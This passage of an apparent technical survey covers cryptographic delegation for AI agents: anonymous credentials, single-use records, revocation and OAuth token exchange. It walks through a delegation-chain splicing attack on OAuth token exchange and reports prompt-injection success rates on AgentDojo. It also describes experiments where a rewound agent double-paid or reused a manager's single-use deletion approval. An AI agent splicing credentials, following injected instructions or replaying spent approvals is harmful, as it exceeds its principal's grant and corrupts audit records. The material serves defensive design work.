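The length of the chain did not affect the size of the proof and barely affected the times. Agents don't usually have long chains, though, and the advantage is smaller for Ada's one or two delegations. In a further test, the holder needed between 0.94 and 1.91 seconds to make the final proof, depending on the settings. In one of the two settings, a program that checked the actual chain was faster for chains of up to two delegations. Wang and colleagues estimate that older schemes need only about 0.2 to 0.5 KB for a simple presentation.

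The security theorems assume a recursive proof system from which one can extract the whole chain behind any accepted proof, even after the attacker has seen many simulated proofs. Wang and colleagues say that the usual security results for such systems don't establish this property. They describe "128-bit" as a nominal target. The root authority must also be honest. A thief who stole the railway's root key could issue vouchers that verifiers couldn't distinguish from real ones, and the anonymity would protect the thief too. The scheme has no way to withdraw a credential, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

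The Plonky2 version signs delegations with one-time keys, and its security proof also assumes that the software never reuses one. If an operator restores an agent from a backup, the restored list of keys may mark a used key as unused. If the agent then delegates part of its task again, it signs two different messages with the same key, which can be enough for an attacker to forge a third.

### Whether the agent learns who delegated to it

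In the third game, the holder may learn its own keys and rights, the root authority, the details of its own presentation, the system's public settings, and whatever the handover reveals about the immediate delegator. Wang and colleagues state that their definition does not hide this last link. The agent in the example can't find out from its credential that Ada's employer exists, but if Ada gives it the credential directly, she is the only person in the chain whose anonymity the theorem doesn't guarantee.

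The credential itself hides more than the definition requires. It contains a commitment, a proof, the agent's key and rights, and a random number. It has no field for the delegator's key, and the proof reveals nothing about the signature that Ada's phone made. The agent would presumably learn her identity only from how the credential was delivered, for example from the account she sent it from. Ada could send it over an anonymous connection or through a broker. If the broker were honest, the theorem would cover her because she would no longer be the last link, but the broker would know who she is.

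A Proof-Carrying Credential hides the delegator's key from the agent, so if a message arrives on Thursday to change the plan, the agent has no key from the grant to check it against. Ada can solve this by including a fresh public key in her instructions and using it only for this errand. She has to plan for this herself, because the credential doesn't provide such a key.

### Credentials that issuers already use

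Most practical anonymous credential schemes need special signatures, but existing services generally use ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature. Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues built what they describe as the first delegatable scheme that works directly on existing credentials (*Delegatable Anonymous Credentials from Legacy Credentials using Recursive zk-SNARKs*, 2026). It starts from a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed login data, so the railway could keep issuing its current tokens. The holder proves in zero knowledge that the token has a valid ECDSA signature and contains the required attributes, and each delegation extends the proof recursively.

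With 64 attributes, a delegation took 1.2 seconds and verification 3.3 milliseconds, and the proof was the same size at every level. These figures are close to those for the Plonky2 version of Proof-Carrying Credentials, which uses the same proof system, but the tests differ too much to rank the two schemes. Reading a web token inside a proof also adds a possible source of error. The token is text, and a poorly written parser might accept "valid voucher" from a field where a customer could type anything. Rometsch and colleagues report that their parser fixes vulnerabilities in earlier work.

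The EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents planned for release by the end of 2026, shows what issuers are likely to use in the near future. According to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), it will at first hold only identity cards, and each credential will consist of separately hashed attributes that a user can reveal one at a time. This limits what a shop learns on one visit, but unlike with an anonymous credential, the user must also show the issuer's signature, which is the same every time. The international standard for mobile driving licences uses the same structure. Mir and colleagues explain that under this standard, the authority can issue many copies with different hashes and signatures, and the holder uses each copy once. If the authority issues only one copy, every use is linkable. The issuer's key may also reveal roughly where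 the holder lives, since each state in the United States issues its own licences.

Delegation is on the wallet's development plan. *On Delegation of Verifiable Presentations from mdoc and BBS Credentials* (Flamini, Gangemi and colleagues, 2025) defines how a wallet holder can authorise someone else to present a credential on her behalf. It gives one construction for mdoc, the format in the wallet's current design, and one for BBS, an anonymous credential scheme. Both are meant to be unforgeable, but only the BBS version is meant to be unlinkable. As of January 2026, *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) rated mdoc as highly mature, with pilots involving more than 550 companies and public authorities. The BBS specifications were still drafts, and the wallet's designers had not selected any zero-knowledge scheme. An agent that presents its principal's documents through the wallet is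 therefore likely to start with the mdoc version, which lets verifiers link its presentations.

### The action approved and the action carried out

A delegated credential shows that the agent has certain rights, but not necessarily that a particular purchase meets every rule that applies at that moment. Fernández-Fernández and Llambí-Morillas define a proof about one specific request. The verifier sees an identifier for the agent, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the version number of the policy, a nonce and a time. The agent keeps its secret key, its attributes and the full text of the request and circumstances private. It proves that it knows the key behind the identifier, that the private texts match the hashes, and that everything together satisfies the policy. Their hypothesis covers a meaningful class of authorisation decisions, but not all of them. The policy has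 to be written as fixed arithmetic rules, and dynamic or procedural policies can't be expressed without recompiling the proof program.

The statement includes the agent's identifier so that another agent can't reuse the proof, and the hash of the request so that a proof for a 40-euro ticket can't authorise one for 400. In this scheme, "principal" means the agent, whose identifier is public. The proof can hide why the agent is allowed to act, but a verifier can link all requests made under the same identifier. Ada stays anonymous only if nobody can connect that identifier to her, so she would need a new one for each errand.

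Fernández-Fernández and Llambí-Morillas's prototype took 352 milliseconds to make a proof and 309 to check it, including the time to start the program, and the proof was 805 bytes. The prototype leaves out the circumstances, the policy version and probably part of the check on the request. The paper's formula requires the private plan to match a SHA-256 hash, but the whole proof consists of 531 arithmetic constraints, and computing SHA-256 normally takes tens of thousands, so the prototype presumably takes the hash as given. They haven't tested delegation from one agent to another. For that, they suggest recursive proofs that authority never grows from one step to the next, a check that Proof-Carrying Credentials already contain.

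Their main theoretical point is that a valid proof concerns the request the agent committed to, but does not force the agent to carry it out. This hardly matters if the railway checks the proof and sells the ticket itself, because it sells what the request describes. It matters more when one system approves and another acts. For example, a gateway at Ada's employer might approve the plan "buy a second-class seat for 40 euros", and the agent might then use a company card to buy something else on the railway's website. Approving a whole plan once is faster than approving each step, but it gives the agent more opportunity to depart from what was approved.

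Circumstances can also change while the request stays the same. A ticket that cost 95 euros when the gateway approved it may cost 105 when the agent pays. *Provable Authority* proposes to shorten the time between approval and payment by checking the agent's authority again just before the transaction, reserving the amount, and then issuing a credential that works for one execution. However, it looks up that authority in an organisation's own records, so it doesn't hide the principal from the system that checks. For actions that the agent carries out elsewhere, Fernández-Fernández and Llambí-Morillas conclude that the verifier needs evidence from the time of execution, such as remote attestation or a signed receipt of the action.

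## What cannot be checked without keeping a record

On Friday morning, two copies of Ada's agent each present her macaroon to the railway. Both tags are correct, and each request is for one ticket under 100 euros before 18:00. The railway should sell one ticket and refuse the other request, but it cannot tell from the token which request came first.

Suppose the railway's software has stored some data *s* and answers a message *m* by calculating V(*s*, *m*). Single use requires V to accept *m* the first time and reject it the second. If accepting *m* leaves *s* unchanged, the second calculation gives the same answer as the first. Randomizing V doesn't help, because a verifier that accepts 99% of first attempts would also accept 99% of second attempts. Better cryptography in the token doesn't help either, because the token is part of *m*.

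A clock lets the railway reject an expired token, but it doesn't show whether somebody has already bought a ticket, so it can't distinguish two requests made while the token is valid. If the railway sends each copy of the agent a different nonce to sign, the two messages differ, but both copies hold the key and can sign. The railway still has to remember that it has already sold a ticket on this voucher.

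The railway also has to check and update its record in one indivisible step. Otherwise two of its servers might both find the voucher unspent and each issue a ticket before either has marked it as spent.

### Who can keep the record

The smallest useful record is a list of the nonces the railway has sent but not yet received back signed. It lasts a few seconds and contains nothing about Ada, but it only prevents replays of a recorded exchange. The railway needs a list of spent vouchers to refuse the second copy of the agent.

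If hotels and shops accept the same vouchers, no single seller has a complete list of those already used. Sellers could check with the issuer, which would then have to be online for every sale and would learn where and when each voucher was used. They could instead share a public log that no single company controls, but each seller would have to wait until its entry was final, and anyone could study the timing of the entries.

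Ada's phone could keep the record instead. Both copies of the agent would need its signature to buy anything, because it would hold the only signing key, and it would sign only one purchase. This would protect Ada from her agents, but she could still cheat the railway by altering her phone.

### How long the list gets

Once a token has expired, the railway can reject it based on its expiry time and delete its entry. The list therefore needs at most as many entries as the number of tokens used per second multiplied by their lifetime in seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, each valid for 300 seconds, that is 300,000 entries, or 9.6 MB at 32 bytes each. If tokens lasted four days, as Ada's grant does, the list would grow to 345.6 million entries, or about 11 GB. This still fits on one machine, so for most services, keeping the list consistent across several servers is harder than storing it.

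The record has a minimum size. Any subset of the *N* valid tokens may have been spent, and the verifier must be in a different state for each subset, because any two subsets differ by at least one token that it should accept in one case and reject in the other. It therefore needs 2^*N* states, which takes *N* bits. A railway that numbered its tokens from 1 to 300,000 could keep the record in 37.5 KB. It needs 256 times as much when customers choose random 32-byte serial numbers, as they do with blind signatures.

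The Agent Payments Protocol gives an agent a signed mandate with an expiry date. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) report that the protocol doesn't require verifiers to enforce single use before that date. They propose a gateway that adds two checks. The first records each mandate's nonce in an indivisible step and refuses the mandate if the nonce is already recorded. The second compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope with a hash in the signed mandate.

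In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates caught none of the attacks, as its design would suggest. The gateway caught all of them, and each check was necessary. Without the hash, an attacker could redirect a mandate to another merchant. The list was needed to stop the same merchant from charging a mandate twice. The procedure took about 3.7 milliseconds, including one millisecond for the list.

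Lan and colleagues put the list's peak size at about 12 MB and conclude that it depends on peak concurrency, but their test ran for only ten seconds. At 10,000 requests a second, it created at most 100,000 entries, which works out to about 120 bytes each. With the 60-second lifetime they propose, the same traffic would produce 600,000 entries and 72 MB, well above their estimate of several megabytes. They also suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds. The gateway would then have to keep its entries five seconds longer, or a spent mandate could briefly become valid again.

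### Agents restored from a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks can return an agent to an earlier saved state after a crash. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has already spent money. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B in the Claude Code program, with a simulated bank that rejected duplicate transfers. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restored agent and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

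The bank did keep a record, but it identified transfers by a reference number that the agent made up. After the restore, the agent rewrote its request with a new number, where a conventional program would normally have reused the old one. For Ada's ticket, the railway should therefore list the voucher's identifier rather than an order number chosen by the agent.

The second experiment used a manager's single-use approval to delete a customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewound the agent to just after it received the approval and pointed it at another customer. Both attempts succeeded when the approval service checked only the signature, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals. Two trials are very few, but the result also follows from the argument about V(*s*, *m*).

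The verifier's own record can be rolled back too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token became valid again after an administrator restored the database from a backup.

ACRFence is a proposed program that would sit between an agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old result without acting again. If it differed, someone would have to approve it as a new branch of the work. Its designers haven't built it, and they note that an attacker might fool the second model. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related tool that works inside the agent framework, where it has to measure how many actions it intercepts.

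### Spending limits

Enforcing a total limit of 100 euros requires a running balance, which a signed token can't contain because its contents don't change when the agent spends. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) divides the checks between a signed token and a gateway in front of the tools. The token states the agent, the session, the permitted action, an expiry time and an initial number of calls. Anyone with the public key can check those claims without contacting the issuer. The gateway checks whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The token has no field for the person behind the agent, so the gateway can enforce the call limit without that person's name.

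An agent can delegate part of its authority through a new token, whose budget must not exceed the original's. That rule alone would let an agent with three calls give three to each of two helpers. To hold the total at three, the gateway has to count both helpers' calls against the same account. A payment service has the same problem when simultaneous requests read the same balance, which is why *Provable Authority* includes a reservation step.

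Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole AgentCap system on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted malicious instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.23% of the time without AgentCap and never with it. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. They ran each condition once. The spending counter probably contributed little to these results, because AgentCap also checks whether sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source. Someone has to label those sources correctly, and some of the remaining attacks used fields that the policy had left unlabelled. On tasks without attacks, AgentCap lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

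### Withdrawing a grant

If Ada cancels the trip on Wednesday, the railway should reject on Thursday a token it would have accepted on Tuesday. The same message must again get a different answer, so something the railway consults has to change. This matters more for agents that run for months. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. In the 435 works they classified, they found more research on accumulating and retrieving such data than on governing it or giving it up.

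The simplest method is to make tokens expire quickly and refuse to renew them after Ada cancels. The railway then needs only a clock, and whoever renews the tokens keeps the record of her cancellation. The agent can still act until its last token expires. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives the number of operations it could carry out in that time as *v* × (*L* + *d*), where *v* is the number of operations per second, *L* the token's lifetime and *d* the delay before news of the withdrawal arrives. An agent that makes two requests a second with five-minute tokens and a ten-second delay could carry out 620 operations after Ada cancels.

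If tokens last longer, the railway can keep a deny list of revoked tokens and delete each entry when the token would have expired. The list is usually short, since people revoke few of their grants, but every verifier needs an up-to-date copy. Each verifier also needs an identifier to look up in the list, which an anonymous credential is designed to hide.

An accumulator avoids showing the identifier by compressing the list of valid grants into a single number. In one version, a manager gives each grant its own prime and publishes a base number raised to the product of all the primes. As with RSA, the results are remainders after division by a number whose factors are secret. Take remainders after division by 55, a base of 2, and three grants with the primes 3, 7 and 11:

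```
published value     2^(3 × 7 × 11) = 13
Ada's witness       2^(7 × 11)     = 7     check: 7^3  = 13
7 is revoked        2^(3 × 11)     = 52
Ada's new witness   2^11           = 13    check: 13^3 = 52
```

The holder of the revoked grant would now need a number whose seventh power is 52. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly find one without the secret factors. Ada's agent can prove in zero knowledge that it knows a witness and a matching prime in its credential, without revealing either. The railway stores only the published value. The manager still needs the list of valid grants, and Ada's agent has to update its witness whenever somebody else's grant is revoked.

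Withdrawal is more complicated when an agent has several sources of authority. Suppose Ada's employer has a booking agent that both the travel desk and her project team have authorised, and the booking agent has authorised a hotel agent. If the travel desk withdraws its grant, both agents should keep working because the project team's grant still covers them. Liu and colleagues draw delegations as a graph, with an arrow for each grant. Removing an arrow *e* from a graph *G* should disable exactly this set of agents:

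```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

reach(G) means every agent reachable from a trusted starting point by following the arrows, and the backslash means "except". If the project team withdraws too, both agents should stop. A system that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would disable neither, because each withdrawal alone leaves another route. In random graphs where agents often had several sources of authority, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases tested.

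They also replayed 500 runs of workflows they built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 withdrawals, an agent should have kept working because it had another source of authority, but the usual method, which disables everything below the withdrawn grant, cut it off every time. A method that used only one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation. Since they designed the workflows, these figures don't measure how often the errors occur in practice.

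VERA is hard to combine with anonymous delegation. To confirm that nobody has left out an agent, the verifier needs a signed list of every authorised agent, and the evidence for a withdrawal is about two thirds the size of the full graph. The guarantee also covers only withdrawals the verifier has heard about, because VERA does not cover how the verifier is notified.

### Serial numbers that reveal only reuse

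Privacy Pass is an internet standard for anonymous tokens. In *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the infrastructure company Cloudflare explains how it would use the standard to limit traffic from AI agents without identifying their users. Privacy Pass's basic tokens are random serial numbers with blind signatures, so a website can recognise a repeated number but not the user.

This limits each token to one use but doesn't limit how many tokens Ada can get. To limit that number, somebody has to recognise her when she asks for tokens. In Cloudflare's example, she logs in to her AI platform, which allows perhaps 100 tokens an hour. The platform has a record of Ada and the website has a record of serial numbers, but they can't match the two. Apple's Private Access Tokens, which also use Privacy Pass, rely on the device's manufacturer instead. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026)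 objects that this ties web access to Apple's rules about acceptable software.

Issuing every token separately costs about half a kilobyte of communication each time. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify a credential, known as ARC, that its holder can present a fixed number of times. The holder has a secret number *m* and a counter *i* that starts at 0. Each presentation includes a tag:

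```
tag = (m + i)^(-1) × T
```

*T* is a point on an elliptic curve, calculated from a context such as "railway, Friday". The exponent -1 means the inverse, the number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by *m* + *i* and divided by a large prime. With the small prime 11, *m* = 4 and a limit of three uses, the inverses of 4, 5 and 6 are 3, 9 and 2, so the tags are 3*T*, 9*T* and 2*T*. In the real scheme nobody can feasibly work back from a tag to *m*, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the holder has a genuine credential and that *i* is below the limit. A fourth presentation would have to repeat a tag, so the railway would know that two presentations came from the same client, but not which client.

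A different context gives different tags, so a hotel can't match its visitors with the railway's. If the context includes the date, the allowance renews each day and the railway can delete the previous day's tags. But the holder has to keep the counter. If an operator restores Ada's agent to an earlier checkpoint, the counter goes back too, and the agent's next presentation repeats an old tag. The railway rejects it and can link the two requests, so Ada loses the purchase and some of her privacy.

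ARC moves much of the work from issuing to checking. In Cloudflare's measurements, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses, and 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 separate tokens of a fast type. But each check took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC and 0.057 with the tokens, so issuing and checking 1,000 uses takes about 741 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with the tokens.

A website can't revoke an ARC credential either. Cloudflare suggests combining ARC with another draft scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens, in which the server replaces the credential after every use. The replacement has a new serial number and a lower balance, and the holder can later prove that the balance is sufficient without revealing it. To cut off an abusive client, the server refuses to issue the replacement. The scheme also deals with copied agents, since the first copy to present the credential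 gets the replacement and the second is left with a spent one. However, an agent can't make several requests at once. In both schemes the issuer and the verifier must share a private key, so an independent hotel couldn't check the railway's credentials.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply ARC to automated web traffic. They acknowledge in the April version of the draft that such a system can't support allow lists, deny lists or audits of a particular bot's behaviour.

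### Recognising Ada on Thursday

The agent has a similar problem with Thursday's message about a later train. It can check the sender against a public key that it stored on Monday. If Ada uses a different key for each service, the services can't match her keys.

Such a key is a service-specific pseudonym. Ada's phone can derive all the key pairs from one secret, so it doesn't have to store each of them. But Ada could return to a service under a new pseudonym by starting from a new secret. To prevent this, a service can require proof that the pseudonym comes from a credential issued only once to each person.

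The ARC tag can serve as such a pseudonym. If the limit is one use, *i* is always 0, and every presentation in the same context has the same tag. The railway would treat a repeated tag as an attempt to spend twice, while another service could treat it as a sign of a returning customer.

Alternatively, Ada can carry the agent's memory for it:

1. On Monday the software around the model writes a note with the terms of the grant, an expiry date and a public key for checking later instructions.
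2. It encrypts the note with a key that it never shares, in a way that exposes any alteration, and sends the result to Ada's phone.
3. It deletes the note.
4. On Thursday the phone returns the sealed note with the new instruction, signed with the matching private key. The software decrypts the note and checks the signature.

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, uses such tickets to resume earlier sessions. The server encrypts the data it needs to resume a session and gives it to the browser as a ticket. When the browser reconnects, it returns the ticket and proves that it has a secret from the first session. The server can store one ticket key for all its visitors instead of a separate record for each.

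A sealed ticket can't show whether it is the latest one. If the note contained Ada's remaining budget, she could spend the money on Wednesday and present Monday's ticket on Thursday, which would still list the full 100 euros. TLS has a related weakness. Its current version lets a browser send data with the ticket before the new connection is fully established, and an attacker can replay that data unless the server remembers recent connections or used tickets. Sealed tickets therefore suit information that does no harm when it is out of date.

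Whether any of these records is a memory of Ada depends on what someone who seized it could learn about her. Apart from the times of purchase, a list of blindly signed serial numbers would look the same if another customer had bought the tickets. A macaroon's identifier may lead to her name in the railway's sales records. A pseudonym links all of her visits, so a year of journeys between the same two stations might identify her even without her name.

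With the sealed ticket, the agent's storage on Tuesday contains only a general key and is the same whoever the principal was. The memory still exists, but reading it requires both the agent's key and Ada's ticket. If the operator destroys the key, every ticket made with it becomes unreadable. Ada can't tell from her ticket whether the operator deleted the note on Monday, because the ticket would be identical if the operator had kept a copy.

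## Delegation protocols for AI agents and the flaws found in them

Ada can hide her name with the tokens and credentials described so far, but most protocols for AI agents build on OAuth, because websites already use it. OAuth tokens normally identify the user, so Ada's agent, the service that checks the token, and the server that issued it might each learn who she is.

Most of the evidence on these protocols comes from reading their specifications. A careful reader can prove that the rules allow a bad outcome but can't tell how often it happens in practice, because developers may have added their own checks or skipped required ones.

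### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Ada has given a booking agent an OAuth token, and the booking agent needs a hotel agent to reserve a room. If the booking agent forwarded the token, the hotel agent would have all the authority that Ada gave the booking agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as the standard RFC 8693, specifies an alternative. The booking agent sends the token to an authorisation server, which checks it and issues a new one, perhaps with narrower permissions.

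The request includes a subject token, which represents the party for whom someone will act, here Ada. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will act, here the hotel agent. If the request has only a subject token, the new token names only Ada. Jones calls this impersonation, because the hotel can't distinguish the agent from Ada within the limits of the token. The hotel's log then shows that Ada reserved the room. If the request has both tokens, the server can issue a new token that names both parties, which Jones calls delegation, and the log shows that the hotel agent reserved the room for Ada.

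A delegation token can also record earlier agents, each nested inside the next:

```
subject: Ada
actor: hotel agent
    actor: booking agent
```

The outermost actor is the current one. When deciding whether to grant access, a service must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones describes the earlier actors as "informational only".

The exchange doesn't cancel the old token, and cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. An optional field, `may_act`, identifies who may act for the subject.

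An ordinary delegation token identifies Ada to the hotel. Any agent that holds the token can also see who she is, because the token is signed but not encrypted. RFC 8693 doesn't require either disclosure. If an agent shouldn't see certain information, the authorisation server must encrypt the token so that only its intended recipient can read it. The RFC also suggests that some tokens should represent only an anonymous or pseudonymous user. With both measures, neither the agents nor the hotel would learn Ada's name from the token. The authorisation server would usually still know it, because it or a partner has to log her in. Hotels could also match her visits if the server gave them all the same pseudonym.

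### A valid record of a delegation that never happened

On 26 February 2026, members of the IETF's OAuth working group received a report of a flaw in this standard, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. In terms of Ada's trip, the attack works like this:

1. An attacker controls the booking agent, which holds Ada's token.
2. The booking agent obtains a credential for the hotel agent, which has only ever worked for another customer. It may find the credential in a shared log, or the hotel agent's operator may hand it over.
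3. It sends the authorisation server Ada's token as the subject token and the hotel agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server checks each one separately, finds both valid and issues the nested token shown above.

The new token has a genuine signature and records that the booking agent passed Ada's authority to the hotel agent. But Ada's task never involved the hotel agent. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same task. In one of the report's examples, a hospital has approved an agent only to write radiology reports, but a spliced token gives the agent access to a doctor's cancer records.

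The attack matters even if services follow the standard and don't rely on earlier actors, because it also falsifies the current actor, which services are supposed to use. If the hotel's system accepts the hotel agent but not the booking agent, the attacker gains access that it didn't have before. The false history matters too, according to the report, because auditors will use any history that appears in a log, and some systems check it for signs that a human was involved.

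How false the record is depends on how the attacker got the credential. If it came from a log, the record attributes the request to an agent that had no part in it. If the hotel agent's operator handed it over, the record is right that the booking agent passed on Ada's authority, but nobody entitled to approve this had done so. Worse, because the exchange leaves Ada's original token valid, a booking agent that kept the token could combine it with the hotel agent's credential and leave itself out of the record entirely.

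The report's argument was checked against the text of the standard with the help of two AI models, and the report describes no test on a running server. A server can prevent the attack without a change to the standard, for example by refusing to let one agent present another's credential. The report cites a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, where a program accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from. That was a different fault, but it suggests that even large companies can miss checks of this kind.

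### Proposed repairs

One proposed repair is to make the `may_act` check compulsory, so that the server rejects any actor that Ada's token doesn't list. This doesn't help if a listed agent is compromised. It is also inconvenient, because Ada would have to list helpers in advance or approve them one at a time, and an agent may not know which helpers it needs until it starts work.

The report's second suggestion is to require each token's intended recipient to be the next actor in the chain, so that the booking agent couldn't combine a token meant for itself with the hotel agent's credential. Its third suggestion is a signed receipt for every step, stating who delegated what to whom and when.

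Several people have since written similar drafts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a field with a separate record for each delegation step. They point out that the existing actor field contains neither the limits applied at each step nor cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that let a service check earlier steps without relying only on whoever issued the latest token.

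Receipts make it harder to remove a name from the chain. To the objection that servers need to remove steps for privacy, the splicing report answers that a service can't currently tell a shortened chain from a spliced one, so the server should replace each missing step with a signed statement of the removal. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six versions of the chain, which range from disclosing every actor to disclosing only the current one. But Ada is the token's subject, not an actor, so shortening the list of actors wouldn't hide her. Proof-Carrying Credentials do hide her and still require a signature for every step, so hiding the principal doesn't inherently conflict with verifying the chain.

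These three documents are individual Internet-Drafts. The OAuth group's own *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (IETF, 2026) is further along, and went out for final comments in the spring as a proposed standard. It is meant to preserve identity and authorisation information when a request passes from one organisation to another.

### Tying the agent to a person

Some designers want the verifier to know who the principal is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting an outsider verify that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is doing. The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends on-behalf-of tokens for the same purpose.

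South and colleagues build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard that extends OAuth. They require a unique cryptographic link between the authorisation and the user's digital identity, which could be an email account, a stronger form of identification or an account within one organisation. An organisational account could be just a staff number, so the verifier might not learn the user's name. They also suggest giving a person's work agent and personal agent separate credentials, each with its own permissions, so that a service can refuse requests that mix the two.

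One of their examples shows that a verifier may need to know more about the agent than about the user. A doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a video, but the agent can only read text. The agent adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, which the doctor overlooks. A credential that described the agent's limits could have led the portal to ask for human review, and it wouldn't have needed to include the doctor's name.

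In Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), each token has one section for the person who gave permission, another for what she permitted, and a list of the agents that have handled the task. Helixar wants companies to be able to remove the first section, which holds Ada's details, before passing the token to an agent. However, the issuer's signature covers that section, so removing it invalidates the signature. Helixar acknowledges this and forbids anyone to present a shortened token for verification. If Ada's name is in the token, the company therefore can't hide it from the agent and still let the agent use the token as proof.

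Helixar's alternative is to put an arbitrary identifier in the token and keep a separate list that matches identifiers to people. The company can later destroy that list and keep the audit records. Or the issuer could sign a hash of Ada's name combined with a long random number. The agent could forward the hash with the signature intact, but it couldn't test the hash against a list of names without the random number.

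The draft also contradicts itself in two places. Each agent is supposed to sign its step with its own private key, but the verifier is supposed to check every step with the issuer's public key. The signatures would match only if every agent had the issuer's private key, and then any agent could forge Ada's original permission. The second contradiction is that the issuer signs the token while the list of steps is still empty, but the verifier checks that signature against the token with its current list. A literal implementation would fail the check as soon as an agent added a step. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but two programmers might fix them differently and produce incompatible systems. Even a corrected version would only record the steps, because the protocol doesn't stop an agent that exceeds its permission.

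### Receipts and payment mandates

The operator, the company that runs the agent, translates what Ada wants into instructions for the model. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, wants Ada to have evidence of what she agreed to:

1. The operator shows Ada its instructions to the agent, together with proposed limits and a time window.
2. Ada signs the limits, the time window and a hash of the instructions.
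3. An append-only log, which nobody can alter without detection, records the hash of this receipt and the time.
4. The agent may start only after the log has confirmed the entry, and it must check the receipt before every action.

The receipt identifies Ada by a public key, so neither the agent nor the railway needs her name. But every log entry also includes a hash of the submitter's key. If Ada submitted her receipts with the same key each time, anyone who could read the log could see that one person had submitted them all, and nobody could edit the log to remove that link.

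Nelson argues that the log is enough to prove any departure from the agreed instructions. This seems too strong, because the log holds only a hash of the instructions Ada approved, so someone still has to find out which instructions the model received. A dishonest operator could give the checking software the approved text and give the model something else. Nelson's draft includes an optional defence, in which special hardware measures the model, its prompt and its settings when Ada signs and again when the agent acts.

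The protocol has a check that would apply to Thursday's message about a later train. Ada's receipt can list the sources the agent may take instructions from, and the agent must then refuse an action that came from any other source. However, the check runs only if the action is labeled with its source, so an unlabeled action passes. As with AgentCap, someone also has to assign the labels correctly.

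Another check blocks legitimate actions. To prevent replays, the agent records a receipt's identifier whenever it checks the receipt, and it refuses any receipt it has already seen in the same session. But it has to check the receipt before every action, so after searching the timetable under Ada's receipt, her agent would have to refuse to buy the ticket. This is probably a mistake, because other parts of the draft clearly assume that a session includes many actions.

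Payment protocols use signed grants too. A merchant can check the signature on a mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol without knowing the user's name, although it can recognise a customer who reuses a key. Whoever charges a card or bank account normally knows who owns it, but Ada avoids this by using her prepaid voucher.

### Keeping names and passwords away from the agent

The software company Red Hat built a demonstration in which agents carry no tokens, check no permissions and hold no information about the user who delegated to them. A separate program, the policy engine, makes every access decision and grants only permissions that both the user and the agent have. For example, a user named Bob can open three of five documents because he has access to the finance and admin departments. He delegates to a summarising agent configured for finance and engineering. They share only finance,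 so the agent can open the finance report and a public document but not the admin policies. If an agent makes a request without acting for a user, the engine refuses it.

The agent in this design doesn't learn the user's identity from a token, but the document service does, because it receives the name of everyone in the chain. The agent could still learn who the user is from the task, for example if someone asks it to summarise "Bob's appraisal".

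Red Hat says that its tokens follow RFC 8693, which makes the user the subject and the agents the actors, but its examples make the latest agent the subject and the user the innermost actor. With two agents in the chain, a service that followed the standard would treat the user as an earlier actor and ignore her permissions. Red Hat's engine checks everyone in the chain, so the demonstration works, but the tokens could be unsafe with another company's software.

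A different approach hides the user's passwords and access tokens rather than her identity. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a delegation server that keeps them in a vault. The agent gets a short-lived token that permits particular operations. To use the token, the agent sends the server a request with proof that it holds the matching key. If the request is within the token's limits, the server takes the user's credential from the vault, calls the outside service and returns only the response. The password manager 1Password also injects credentials outside the model.

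Someone who hijacks such an agent can do anything its current token permits, but can't steal a credential for later use elsewhere. Sweeney limits tokens to one hour and recommends 15 minutes. After Ada withdraws a grant, the server must disable the token within one second and everything derived from it within five. The server also signs a receipt for every delegation to defend against splicing.

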